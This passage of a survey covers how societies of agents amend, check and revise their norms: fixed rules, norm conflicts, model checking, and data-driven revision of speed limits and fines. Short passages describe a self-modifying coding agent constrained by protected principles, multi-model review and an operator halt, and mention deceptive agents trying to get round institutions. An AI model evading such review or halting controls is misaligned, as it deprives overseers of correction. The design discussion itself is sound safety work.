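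An amendment's validity can also depend on the effects it would have. In one of King and colleagues' examples, a government's amendment is valid only if it does not make anyone a criminal at a past date when they were not one under the previous version. To check this condition, an interpreter must first work out what the past would look like under the amended rules.

### Who may change the rules for changing rules?

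If one norm gives the committee the power to change the page limit, another could specify who may change that norm, and so on without end. Artikis stops the regress by fixing the top level. Level 2 always requires a 75% majority, and the members have no procedure for changing that. Adding a level 3 would let the members change that majority, but the rules of level 3 would then be fixed.

Another way to stop it is to let the rule for amendments apply to itself. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of language-model agents that pass proposals with 70% approval. The first article of the town's constitution allows the constitution itself to be revised at that threshold. The article refers to 70% of all agents, but the description of the voting mechanism refers to 70% of the eligible agents present at the town hall. In a town of ten agents with five eligible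 agents present, a revision would need seven votes under the article and four under the voting mechanism.

Under such a rule, 70% of the agents could lower the threshold to 51%, which would permit the manoeuvre that subjects 3 and 5 used. They could also raise it to 100%. A single agent could then block every later change, including a return to 70%.

Rules that apply to themselves can also produce contradictions if retroactive changes are allowed. King and colleagues describe a country where both a monarch and a parliament can make laws. The monarch orders everyone to paint their fences white. Parliament then repeals the monarch's power from a date before the order, so the order becomes invalid too. This is unusual but consistent. Suppose instead that parliament uses its power of retroactive repeal to abolish that same power from last year onwards. If the repeal is valid, parliament had no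 power to make it, so it is invalid. If it is invalid, parliament still had the power, so nothing prevents the repeal from being valid.

King and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the interpreter leave out an amendment that would undermine itself. The interpreter selects the consistent histories that keep the most amendments, starting with the earliest. Parliament's repeal of its own power would therefore have no effect.

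Members can rely on rules that nobody can change. A minority might join a system only if no majority could ever take away its vote. But a mistake in such a rule is permanent, and a rule that worked at first may stop working as the membership changes. For example, if a conference's fixed rule requires three named chairs to agree to any amendment, no one can amend anything once one of them leaves.

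In software, a fixed rule usually binds only the agents. Whoever controls the server can edit the rules or restart the system with different ones. In practice, the chain of rules about who may change the rules therefore ends with a person or organisation outside the system, and members need to know who that is before they can judge how fixed the rules are.

### Fixed commitments in proposals from 2026

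Several designs from 2026 let agents change some rules but make other commitments fixed or much harder to change. *Ouroboros* (2026) does this for a single coding agent, which may rewrite its code, its prompts and the profile that describes its identity, but cannot delete or demote the five core principles in its constitution. One of the five requires several models to review any change the agent makes to itself, so the amendment procedure is also protected. An operator can halt every process at any time, and nothing in the constitution may delay this. Because the design has only one agent, it provides no evidence about how a society with conflicting interests would treat such a core.

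*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons to propose an architecture for agents that meet across the internet without a central organiser. Human value commitments constrain the rules of governance, which constrain what economic activity the agents may carry out. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, which uses hardly any energy but controls a furnace that uses a lot. Program code on blockchains would enforce the order.

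Ruan used this scheme to assess OpenClaw, an existing network of agents, and found public evidence for at most 19% of the 64 functions the scheme calls for. This measures how much of the architecture OpenClaw lacks, not whether a society with all 64 functions would work better, and there is no experiment with the proposed architecture. Ruan calls the architecture a design specification rather than a prediction of behaviour, and accepts that deceptive agents would try to get round its institutions.

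The most concrete division between the two kinds of rule comes from Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*. Ghoroghi calls a rule entrenched if changing it takes a more demanding procedure than changing an ordinary rule. An entrenched rule is therefore still amendable. In the worked example, agents represent the operator and tenants of an office building, the electricity grid and the building's carbon account:

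| | Comfort band | Heat ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Between 21 and 26°C in summer | Never above 28°C in occupied zones |
| **Status** | Ordinary | Entrenched |
| **How to change it** | The tenants' agent may relax it by up to one degree for compensated events, with logged consent | Notice, consent from every class of party, and human sign-off |

The ceiling protects people who take no part in the bargaining, such as occupants who are especially vulnerable to heat. Ghoroghi says 28°C is a political choice, not a physical constant. Existing norm languages could express the two tiers, but Ghoroghi thinks they lack a theory of which rules to entrench and how hard each should be to change.

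A computer model of the building checks every command before it reaches the equipment. On a summer afternoon, the grid's agent asks for a cut of 120 kW and offers to pay for it. The operator's agent proposes to cut 150 kW by letting the building warm up, and the tenants' agent agrees to raise the top of the comfort band to 27°C. The model predicts 27.5°C, plus or minus 1°C. Because the temperature might reach 28.5°C, the system blocks the command. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kW. The model now predicts 26.9°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the system allows the command.

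The system checks the central prediction against the comfort band and the worst case against the ceiling, so a larger margin of error makes the ceiling stricter. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the worst case for the second plan would be 28.1°C, and the system would block that plan too. The model's margin is re-estimated every week, so the highest central prediction the system accepts can change without anyone amending the entrenched rule.

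A faulty sensor or an outdated calibration could lead the system to block or allow the wrong commands, so Ghoroghi proposes a public log, human adjudication of appeals and compensation for errors. Ghoroghi also proposes version control for the enforcement code, because entrenching a rule is pointless if someone can silently alter the program that enforces it. The proposal is a research agenda. The figures in the example are illustrative, and Ghoroghi reports no experiments with the design, in a real building or in simulation.

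## Can the effect of a norm be predicted before it is adopted?

Suppose a programme committee is about to vote on whether to ban reviewers from reviewing their co-authors' papers. The members might ask whether the ban is consistent with the existing norms, so that everyone can obey all of them at once, whether it would achieve its goal of fairer reviews if everyone obeyed it, and whether reviewers will obey it. The answers are independent. A consistent ban that everyone obeys could still leave reviews as biased as before if reviewers mostly favour friends they have never written with.

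Formal methods can determine whether norms are consistent and whether obeying them guarantees a goal, if the system and the goal can be described precisely. They can't establish whether agents will obey, but they can work out what follows if the agents do, or how much worse off the agents would be if they didn't.

### A review that is both due and forbidden

The ban could stand next to the duty to review like this:

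```
review_due:    assigned(R,P)                -> O(R, uploaded(R,P))  by reviews_close
coauthor_ban:  author(A,P) & coauthors(R,A) -> F(R, reviewed(R,P))  until decision(P)
```

The chair has assigned paper 547 to Ines, who once co-wrote a paper with its author, Noor. Ines will break one of the two norms whatever she does.

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, give a test that finds such cases automatically. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission if all three of these conditions hold:

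1. Some choice of values for the variables makes both norms refer to the same agent and the same act.
2. Those values satisfy the restrictions in both norms.
3. The periods in which the two norms are active overlap.

Their norms have no triggering conditions, so the conditions in this example have to be treated as restrictions on R and P. The values R = ines and P = 547 satisfy them, and both norms apply until reviewing closes. But a program that compares the norms word for word would find no conflict, because one concerns `uploaded` and the other `reviewed`. To find the conflict, it also needs a rule that anyone who uploads a review of a paper has reviewed it. Santos, Zahn and colleagues call this an indirect conflict in their survey, *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*. Vasconcelos and colleagues can detect indirect conflicts, but only after someone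 has written down which acts involve which others.

Some conflicts arise only in certain circumstances. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' main example, a military team must evacuate stranded aid workers, must not share intelligence from its drones, and must not fly helicopters in bad weather. The team can obey all three norms until the weather turns bad. The team then needs help from a second team on the ground, which can't act without the intelligence. Similarly, Ines had no problem until the chair assigned her paper 547. A check at design time can show the chair that such an assignment is possible, while a check at runtime finds it once it has happened.

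Lawyers have standard rules for deciding which of two conflicting norms prevails. Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher authority prevails, under *lex posterior* the more recent one, and under *lex specialis* the more specific one. Vasconcelos and colleagues write the first two as policies that a program can apply. The choice of rule can change what an agent is obliged to do. If the committee adopted the ban in January and the duty to review in February, *lex posterior* would oblige Ines to review her co-author's paper, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

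When two norms conflict, Vasconcelos and colleagues curtail the losing norm, narrowing it just enough to remove the overlap. In one example, an agent must place a sensor somewhere with x between 10 and 50 and y between 5 and 45, but must not place it where x is between 5 and 60 and y between 15 and 40. If the obligation prevails, the ban still applies in two strips, where x is at least 5 but below 10, and where x is above 50 and at most 60. If the co-author ban prevails over Ines's duty, she must still review all her other papers, and the chair has to find another reviewer for paper 547.

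When a system adopts a new norm, Vasconcelos and colleagues' algorithm compares it with every existing one and curtails one norm in each conflicting pair. If no policy covers a pair, it curtails the new norm, which is the reverse of *lex posterior*. This can take a lot of computation, because a new norm that conflicts with n old ones that have c restrictions each may split into cⁿ versions, or 59,049 for ten conflicts and three restrictions each. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely in practice. To remove a norm, the system restores the set it had before adopting that norm and adopts all the later ones again, so that any norm the removed one had curtailed regains its full scope.

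*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2025) offers a newer method for resolving conflicts between norms, which aims to keep the most important and relevant ones. eFLINT has no explicit way to rank norms. It treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission, so the two cannot contradict each other. Van Binsbergen and colleagues note that a language with explicit prohibitions would need a priority mechanism.

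All the conflict-detection methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed compare only two norms at a time. Suppose a conference has 600 papers and 300 committee members. Every paper must get three reviews, no member may write more than five, and nobody outside the committee may review. The papers need 1,800 reviews, but the committee can write at most 1,500, so the three norms conflict even though any two of them are compatible. To detect this conflict, a program has to show that no course of events satisfies all three norms.

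### Testing every course of events

Model checking can predict the effect of a norm before it is adopted. The designer describes the system as a set of states, such as which reviews are on the server, and transitions between them, such as a reviewer uploading a review. A run is a complete path through the states. In their 2018 survey, Alechina, Dastani and Logan explain how norms alter such a model. A regimented norm removes the transitions or runs that would break it. A norm with a sanction keeps them all but marks each state in which a violation occurs. The model checker then tests whether the altered system has the property the designer wants.

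Designers write these properties in a temporal logic. In the one called CTL, AG means "at every point on every run", AF means "sooner or later on every run from here", and EF means "sooner or later on at least one run from here". The committee might want

AG (submitted(547) → AF reviewed(547))

so that if an author submits paper 547, somebody is certain to review it eventually. The norm `review_due` does not secure this, because the model still contains runs in which Ines, Tomas and Wen accept the sanction and upload nothing. If the designer discards every run with a violation and tests the rest, the property may hold. The result then depends on the assumption that reviewers obey.

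Alechina, Dastani and Logan have also developed logics that keep those runs and add up the sanctions incurred on them. A designer can use them to test whether agents could reach a bad state without incurring at least a given set of sanctions. For example, a designer might find that a reviewer can't skip three reviews without getting three marks on next year's reviewer list. The test establishes which sanctions reviewers would incur, but whether they would skip the reviews anyway depends on how much they care about the list.

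Properties can also be proved by logical deduction. Dastani and colleagues do this for their train station. They prove that no passenger can enter and then board without a ticket:

1. A passenger who enters without a ticket is on the platform without one.
2. If that passenger boards, the passenger is on the train without a ticket.
3. Being on the train without a ticket counts as the special violation `viol⊥`.
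4. No state of the system can contain `viol⊥`, so the passenger cannot board.

They also state, without proof, that a passenger who buys a ticket before entering does not end up with a fine. This property needs the further condition that the passenger starts without a fine, because buying a ticket doesn't cancel an existing fine in their language. Dastani and colleagues restrict their method to closed systems.

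Checking a norm can be worthless if the norm is badly translated into logic. In 2015 Guido Governatori argued that temporal logic is unsuited to real legal norms, using an example with two data protection rules. Nobody may collect personal data without a court's authorisation, though destroying the data makes up for a breach. Nobody may collect medical data unless collecting personal data is permitted. In Governatori's translation, someone could collect both kinds illegally, destroy the personal data and still comply. Alechina, Dastani and Logan reply that the fault is in the translation, which treats "forbidden" as "never happens". Once someone had collected personal data, collecting it no longer counted as forbidden, so the ban on collecting medical data lapsed too. They instead use temporal logic to describe directly which runs comply, and the run in Governatori's example is then a violation.

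The time needed to check a CTL property is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the system. A conference with 1,800 reviews, each either on the server or not, has 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible states. Designers therefore often check a much smaller version of the system.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe model checking for eFLINT, which a student translated into the input language of the model checker nuXmv. The Clingo version of eFLINT also supports model checking. Bounded model checking examines runs only up to a certain length, requires a finite number of possible facts, and treats every unrecorded fact as false. The designer can put these limits in a separate extension, for example by allowing only three bidders in an auction, and leave them out of the version that runs the real auction.

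A search will not find a fault that lies outside its limits. For instance, the auction's price formula gives a wrong price if David lowers the increment from 20 to 10 after two or more bids. A search finds this fault if it allows three bids, but not if it stops after two.

### A goal that no fixed set of norms achieves

The models so far have one set of norms throughout. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, define a dynamic normative system, in which the norms depend on a changing normative state as well as on the state of the world. It has four parts:

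N = (Q, δₙ, δᵤ, q₀)

Q is the set of normative states and q₀ is the initial one. The function δₙ gives the combinations of actions forbidden in each state of the world and each normative state. The function δᵤ determines the next normative state when the world changes. A static system is the special case with only one normative state, so it forbids the same combinations of actions every time a given state of the world recurs.

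In Huang and colleagues' example, a producer can make one item at a time, and two consumers keep asking for one. The goal is that every request will eventually be met:

AG (request → AF served)

A static system has only three options for the state in which both consumers are waiting. (It can't forbid serving either of them, because norms must always leave some action available.)

| Static norm | Result |
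|---|---|
| Do not serve consumer 1 | Consumer 1 waits forever |
| Do not serve consumer 2 | Consumer 2 waits forever |
| No restriction | The producer may serve the same consumer every time |

A dynamic system achieves the goal by using the normative state to record whose turn it is, so the producer must serve consumer 1 in one round and consumer 2 in the next.

This proves that some goals require norms with a memory, but not that anyone has to amend the norms, since most people would describe the solution as one permanent rule to take turns. But the definition also covers systems that switch between sets of rules, such as one for normal operation and another for a cyber-attack, as long as the designer specifies all the sets and switches in advance.

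Designing dynamic norms automatically is harder than designing static ones. Deciding whether any set of static norms achieves a given goal is NP-complete: a program can check a proposed solution quickly but may take exponential time to find one. Huang and colleagues prove that the same problem for dynamic norms is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. They still find the result encouraging because it shows that a program can always get an answer and that the number of normative states needed is limited, though it may be exponential.

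Unless the norms are published, a newcomer may know which normative systems are possible but not which one is in force. Suppose the producer either serves consumers in a fixed rotation or keeps a queue. If everyone always has a request waiting, both systems serve consumers in the same order and the newcomer can't tell them apart. If it can cancel a request and ask again, it can find out, because it will lose its place only if there is a queue. A program can decide in polynomial time whether a newcomer will always identify the system, however it behaves. Deciding whether there is some way of behaving that would reveal the system is PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder.

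Huang and colleagues assume that agents can't break the norms. They suggest attaching costs to actions instead of forbidding them, but leave this to future work.

### Checking again after a change

A proof about one set of norms does not establish anything about the next set. If the members of a system can change its norms, a designer can either check every reachable set before the system starts or check each change before it takes effect.

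A designer can realistically check every specification in advance if there are few of them. In Artikis's protocol for sharing a resource, members can choose among only 21 specifications for the base level. But the designer also has to check the switches between specifications. In the auction, an increment of either 20 or 10 works well if it is kept throughout, but switching from one to the other after two bids causes a violation. The model must therefore include the changes as transitions, along with any duties that remain in force after them.

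Such models grow quickly. A conference with 20 optional norms has more than a million possible sets of norms (2²⁰). Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer's logic of norm change, in which adding a norm duplicates the system's states. In one copy the norm's effect is active, and in the other somebody has repaired it, for instance by buying a rail subscription after entering a station without one. Ten such additions could multiply the number of states by 1,024. If agents can write new rules in their own words, there is no complete list of norms to check.

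Checking each change as it comes up avoids the need for a list. The check has to start from the current state of the system, including existing duties, because a norm that is harmless at the start of an auction may cause harm after two bids. The new norm must also be in a form the model checker can read. If the rules are in ordinary language, a community can instead simulate a proposed law before voting on it, which shows how agents behave under it in one set of circumstances.

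A change that only blocks more actions needs little checking. Every remaining run was possible before, so anything that was true of all runs is still true, provided that the change never leaves the agents without an available action. But the change may break a guarantee that something remains possible. For example, a producer that could serve consumer 1 no longer can if a new norm bans it. A change that permits more actions can create new runs, so the designer has to check everything again.

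Change-impact analysis, which already exists for rules about access to computer systems, may help with such changes. It shows what a new policy would alter, and van Binsbergen and colleagues think it would also be useful for norm languages. At the conference, it might show that a new definition of "co-author" would take papers away from 40 reviewers who had already started to review them. The committee could then judge whether that is acceptable without stating every goal as a formula.

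Checking a change at runtime also delays it, and nobody can be sure for how long. Suppose the server fails an hour before reviewing closes and the chair wants to extend the deadline, but the model checker is still running when the hour is up. If the system blocks unchecked changes, hundreds of reviewers miss the deadline. If it allows them, anyone who wants to avoid the check can propose a change too complicated to check in time.

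## Can a system revise its norms from its own records?

A program can propose better norms from records of how agents behaved, if somebody can tell which of that behaviour did harm. The records might cover several years of a conference's papers, reviews and violations, or thousands of journeys a day on a busy road. The program doesn't need a model of how the agents make decisions, which is useful because the designer of an open system doesn't have one. Most of the research on this predates language-model agents and uses simulated traffic in which drivers follow simple fixed rules.

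### A norm as a classifier

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a norm as a classifier that sorts traces into those that comply with it and those that violate it. Separately, an evaluator, either a person or a program, labels each trace as good or bad for the system's goals. The ideal norm forbids every bad trace and allows every good one.

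Their smallest example has four traces, an existing norm n and a revised norm n′:

| Trace | Label | Under n | Under n′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ₁ | Good | Complies | Complies |
| γ₂ | Bad | Complies | Violates |
| γ₃ | Good | Violates | Complies |
| γ₄ | Bad | Violates | Violates |

On a motorway, γ₂ could be a truck that kept to the speed limit but polluted heavily, and γ₃ a car that briefly exceeded the limit on an otherwise clean and quick journey. Sorting the traces by label and by norm n gives a four-cell table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

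| | n allows it | n forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good trace** | γ₁ (true positive) | γ₃ (false negative) |
| **Bad trace** | γ₂ (false positive) | γ₄ (true negative) |

The accuracy of a norm is the share of traces that it sorts correctly:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all traces

The accuracy of n is 2/4, or 50%, and that of n′ is 100%.

Labelling the traces separately helps because norms and goals often can't be expressed in the same terms. A collision depends partly on other drivers and on the weather, so a city that wants fewer collisions can't usefully forbid drivers to collide, but it can forbid the speeds at which the records show many collisions.

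### Why a perfect norm is hard to find

Some records don't fit any norm that consists of a condition, a prohibited or obligatory state, and a deadline. Dell'Anna and colleagues gave an example in 2021 with one good trace, (s₁, s₂, s₃), and one bad trace, (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃). Such norms can depend on the order of states, but not on how many times in a row a state occurs. If each state covers one minute, no such norm can forbid a car from standing at a junction for two minutes but allow it to stand there for one.

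Even when a perfect norm exists, finding it is NP-complete. The proof translates a standard puzzle into traces. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". For each variable xᵢ there are two states, uᵢ for true and vᵢ for false. Some of the traces force any perfect prohibition to have s as its condition and t as its prohibited state, and to treat exactly one of uᵢ and vᵢ as a deadline. The clause then becomes a good trace:

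(s, u₁, v₂, u₃, t)

This trace complies only if there is a deadline between s and t, which means at least one part of the clause is true. A prohibition that fits all the traces therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and vice versa. A fast method for finding perfect norms would solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which no known method does.

Finding the smallest change to an existing norm that makes it fit the records is NP-complete too. A designer may want the smallest change because people have already accepted the old norm.

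### Proposing candidates and choosing one

In practice, Dell’Anna and colleagues settle for a norm that fits the records better than the old one. Their method, Data-Driven Norm Revision (DDNR), first synthesises candidate norms and then selects one of them. It works only on prohibitions. One of their examples bans cars from exceeding 70 km/h between kilometre 2 and kilometre 7 of a motorway. DDNR could revise any of its three parts:

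| Part | To forbid more | To forbid less |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition:** a car reaches km 2 | Include trucks | Start at km 3 |
| **Prohibited state:** speed above 70 km/h | Ban speeds above 60 km/h | Ban only speeds above 80 km/h |
| **Deadline:** km 7 | End at km 9 | End at km 5 |

DDNR can also combine changes in both directions. It takes the new values from the records, so if drivers broke a 40 km/h limit at 41, 44 and 50 km/h, those speeds become candidates for a higher limit. In the experiments, DDNR considered only the eight closest values of each kind, which kept the number of candidates manageable but could exclude the best norm.

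The selection step then picks the most accurate candidate. Dell'Anna and colleagues illustrate this with six good and six bad traces:

| Candidate | Good traces it allows | Bad traces it forbids | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 75% |
| n₂ | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 50% |
| n₃ | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 67% |

DDNR would choose n₁. But if every bad trace were a fatal crash, most people would prefer n₃, which prevents them all. A designer can replace accuracy with a measure that gives more weight to one kind of error, but someone then has to decide, without an answer from the records, how many harmless journeys to forbid in order to prevent one harmful one.

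### The motorway experiment

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR on a simulated 10 km motorway with cars and trucks. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it and drove as fast as they could. A journey was labelled good if the vehicle always emitted less than 100 grams of CO₂ per second and finished in less than 450 seconds, an average speed above 80 km/h. DDNR received these labels but not the emission and travel-time goals behind them. In each of 100 simulations, 1,500 vehicles drove under a randomly chosen speed norm, which DDNR then revised.

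The original norms had an average accuracy of 54%, only slightly above the 52.5% that a norm forbidding nothing would have scored, since 52.5% of the journeys were good. Most of these random norms were too weak, and only about 7% of journeys violated them. Accuracy rose to 56% when DDNR could only weaken the norms, to 75% when it could only strengthen them, and to 78% when it could change them in any direction. Choosing at random among the candidates in the 78% case gave an accuracy of 51%, so the gain depended on the selection step.

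The improvement was much smaller on journeys from different traffic:

| Journeys used to test the norms | Original norms | Revised norms |
|---|---|---|
| The ones DDNR used for the revision | 54% | 78% |
| A quarter that DDNR had not used | 53% | 78% |
| New journeys with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

The journeys in the second row took place under the same norm as the journeys DDNR used, so the two sets were similar. In the third row, the median rose only from 61% to 62%, which suggests that some large improvements account for much of the higher average. All three tests measure how well a norm sorts past journeys. Dell'Anna and colleagues did not put the revised norms into force to see whether more journeys would then be good.

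High accuracy can also be misleading, because a norm that classifies past journeys perfectly may not be a sensible traffic rule. In at least one simulation, practically every journey was bad, and a candidate norm scored 100% by forbidding them all.

In another experiment, a speed norm and a norm on the distance between vehicles applied together. DDNR either revised each norm separately or looked for the best pair. The average results per 1,500 journeys were:

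| | Original norms | Revised separately | Revised as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good journeys that break at least one norm | 43 | 92 | 38 |
| Bad journeys that break neither norm | 688 | 207 | 355 |

Revising the norms separately left fewer bad journeys unpunished, but it would have punished more than twice as many drivers for good journeys. A norm that is accurate by itself may therefore be a poor addition to a set of norms.

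DDNR assumes the labels are correct. On the motorway, a journey of 451 seconds got the same bad label as one of an hour. Some goals, such as preventing traffic jams, are also hard to turn into labels for single journeys, because a jam involves many vehicles. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a truck's journey that occurs ten times, once during a jam. If only that occurrence has a bad label, a norm that forbids such journeys classifies one correctly and nine incorrectly, so DDNR would tend not to select it. They left experiments with inconsistent labels to future work.

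The method does not protect against labels that are consistently wrong. If a conference treated a review as good whenever the paper's author rated it highly, a revised norm might forbid blunt reviews. Labels can also introduce policies that nobody has discussed. The simulator's standard truck can emit up to 120 grams of CO₂ per second, and the norms can refer to vehicle type, so a revision could be stricter for trucks.

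### Changing only the fine

A system can also leave the norm as it is and change the sanction. Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, did this for agents with known budgets. An agent's budget is the most that it will pay in order to break the norm. In their example, 60% of the agents have a budget of 2, 30% have a budget of 3, and 10% have a budget of 0. An agent has a reason to violate the norm if the fine is no higher than its budget:

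| Fine | Budgets that cover it | Share of agents with a reason to violate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2 and 3 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% |
| 4 | None | 0% |

Raising the fine from 1 to 2 has no effect, while raising it from 2 to 3 removes the reason to violate the norm for 60% of the agents. One passage implies that a fine of 3 would make everyone comply, but this contradicts the paper's definitions. The actual share of violations may be lower than these figures, since a driver in a traffic jam can't exceed the speed limit.

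To decide whether it wants more or fewer violations, the system uses a Bayesian network, a model that stores how probable each event is given certain others. Here the network links the context, such as heavy traffic, to whether drivers obey the norm, and links both to whether the system reaches its goals. The system updates the probabilities from its records. For any given context,

P(goals) = P(goals | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(goals | violated) × P(violated)

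Suppose the system reaches its goals 90% of the time when drivers obey the norm and 40% of the time when they don't. With a fine of 2, up to 90% of the agents in the example violate the norm. If 90% do, the system reaches its goals 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. Each percentage point fewer violations adds half a point, so to reach 75% the system has to reduce violations by 60 points, to 30%. According to the table, this requires a fine of 3.

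Dell'Anna and colleagues call this calculation the sensitivity strategy. Their simpler synergy strategy uses the network only to decide whether to aim for more or fewer violations, then tries the nearest fine that should have that effect.

They tested both on a simulated two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. The goals were to keep trips short and to have fewer than 10% of cars standing still. The system could set a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3 for each of the four contexts, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations. There were two speed limits and three mixtures of bold and cautious drivers. The table gives the average number of steps each method took to find a combination that met the target. The last three methods search nearby combinations without using the network:

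| Method | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4.98 |
| Synergy | 14.73 |
| The 10 nearest combinations | 31.48 |
| The 20 nearest combinations | 36.25 |
| All combinations within 8 units of fine | 209.44 |

The hardest case had mostly cautious drivers and a limit of 3 metres per second. Only ten combinations met the target, and all ten required some drivers to break the limit. In light traffic with an obstacle, for example, the share of violations had to be between 9% and 17%. Sensitivity needed 14 steps on average, the best search without the network needed 29, and synergy needed 50.

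In that case the limit itself was probably too low. The system could not raise it, so it used the fine to control how many drivers sped. Those who did were the ones willing to pay the most. A driver who read the published limit would not learn that the system relied on some drivers to break it.

An earlier version could replace the norms themselves. Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, compared how often a city's traffic met its goals when a norm was switched off, obeyed or violated:

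- If the goals are most likely without the norm, the system disables or relaxes it.
- If the norm helps more when agents violate it than when they obey it, the system relaxes it.
- If the norm helps more when agents obey it, and violations best explain the failures, the system strengthens or alters it.
- If it helps more when agents obey it, but the failures occur despite obedience, the system keeps or strengthens it.

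*Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020), by the same three researchers, continued the work on fines. It still required knowledge of the agents' preferences, which is hard to obtain in an open system. Drivers also have a reason to lie about what they would pay if they expect their answers to affect the fine. DDNR was partly an attempt to do without knowing agents' preferences.

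### Institutions that adjust themselves

*Towards Self-configuration in Autonomic Electronic Institutions* (Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2007) models a road junction as an electronic institution that adjusts its own norms. Each car has licence points and loses some for each offence. When a car runs out of points, a new car replaces it. The institution can change how many points a car loses for an offence. Its goals are to keep collisions, cars in accidents, offences and blocked cars within set limits. An institution that could also change a norm's preconditions, as the paper's model allows, might meet the limit on offences by counting fewer acts as offences.

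A genetic algorithm searches for the best penalties. It simulates the same population of cars under several sets of penalties and scores the results against the goals, then combines and randomly varies the sets to produce new ones. Harsh or useless penalties do no damage in a simulation, but the results are only as good as the model of the drivers. A follow-up by Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar used case-based reasoning, which adapts solutions from similar past cases, to adjust an institution as its population changed.

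Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, built a program called IRON that writes norms from scratch while the system runs. Their simulated junction starts with no norms. After a collision, IRON takes the situation just before it, as one of the drivers would have seen it to the left, in front and to the right, and creates a norm that obliges cars in that situation to stop. It then scores each norm in two ways:

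effectiveness = safe uses / (safe uses + 5 × uses that ended in a collision)

necessity = 2 × harmful violations / (2 × harmful violations + harmless violations)

If cars follow a norm eleven times and one of these ends in a collision, which is weighted as 5, the norm's effectiveness is 10 / (10 + 5), or 67%. IRON adds these scores to a running average, drops norms that do badly, and merges similar norms that do well.

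In a typical run, the first collision happened at time step 13. IRON tried 16 norms and had reduced them to four by step 3,349, after which cars that obeyed them no longer collided. One of the four obliges a car to stop for any car approaching from its left. Cars took 27 steps on average to cross, compared with 46 under simulated traffic lights and 19 on an empty road.

IRON can measure whether a norm is necessary only if some cars break it. If the system regimented its norms, it would never get this evidence and might keep an unnecessary norm indefinitely. However, IRON never found a stable set of norms when cars broke more than 80% of them, though it always did when they broke up to 50%. Even with few violations, 100 runs produced about 20 different sets of norms for the same junction, so a driver could not have predicted which rules would result.

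Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues later worked on producing smaller sets of norms, in *Online Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems* (2015). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews the methods that followed. One, by Riad and Golpayegani, weighs conflicting goals against each other, and another creates norms in response to agents' requests.

### Language models as authors of norms

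DDNR can only rearrange terms that already occur in its notation, and IRON can only use the actions and situations in its grammar. A language model can write a norm about anything it can describe. In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026), one prompt gives a model a management goal for a society of agents and the available roles, actions and kinds of evidence. The model must write one norm with a trigger, a duty or ban, a means of enforcement and a route of appeal, the last of which neither DDNR nor IRON could add.

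That prompt supplies a goal but no labelled records, so the norm depends on the model's judgement of what would work. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting a language model write candidate norms and then testing them against records, as DDNR's selection step does. Somebody would still have to translate each candidate into conditions a program can check, and the records might not contain the relevant facts. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions* instead tests whole sets of rules written by a language model in simulation.

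### Cause and effect

The records show which behaviour went together with good results, but not necessarily what caused them. Suppose heavy traffic forces everyone to drive slowly. Drivers then obey the speed limit and their trips take a long time, while in light traffic some drivers speed and everyone arrives quickly. A system that ignored traffic density would conclude that obeying the limit makes trips longer. The ring-road network avoids this mistake because it includes traffic density, but it can't account for a cause that nobody has thought to measure, such as fog.

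IRON similarly can't identify which norm was at fault when several apply in a collision, so it counts the collision against all of them. As a result, the final norms had an average effectiveness of only about 90%, although they prevented every collision between cars that obeyed them.

An existing norm can also keep a system from collecting the evidence it needs to improve that norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit so low that it causes a traffic jam, making every journey bad even though every driver obeys. DDNR can forbid those journeys only by making the norm stricter, but the remedy is to raise the limit. The researchers suggest collecting records under different norms, and sometimes under none.

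The ring-road system tries out different fines, so its evidence about them is better than old records alone could provide. But on a real road, people would have to pay the experimental fines. If the weather changed at the same time as the fine, the system might also attribute an effect of the weather to the fine.

### Drivers who adapt, and newcomers

Real agents may react to a new norm in ways that the records don't show. On the simulated motorway, emissions depend on acceleration as well as speed. If a revised norm lowered the speed limit on one stretch, drivers could obey it there, then accelerate hard to make up the time and pollute more than before. The old records wouldn't contain this behaviour because drivers had no reason for it. Revising the norm again with new records may help, but drivers can adapt to that revision too.

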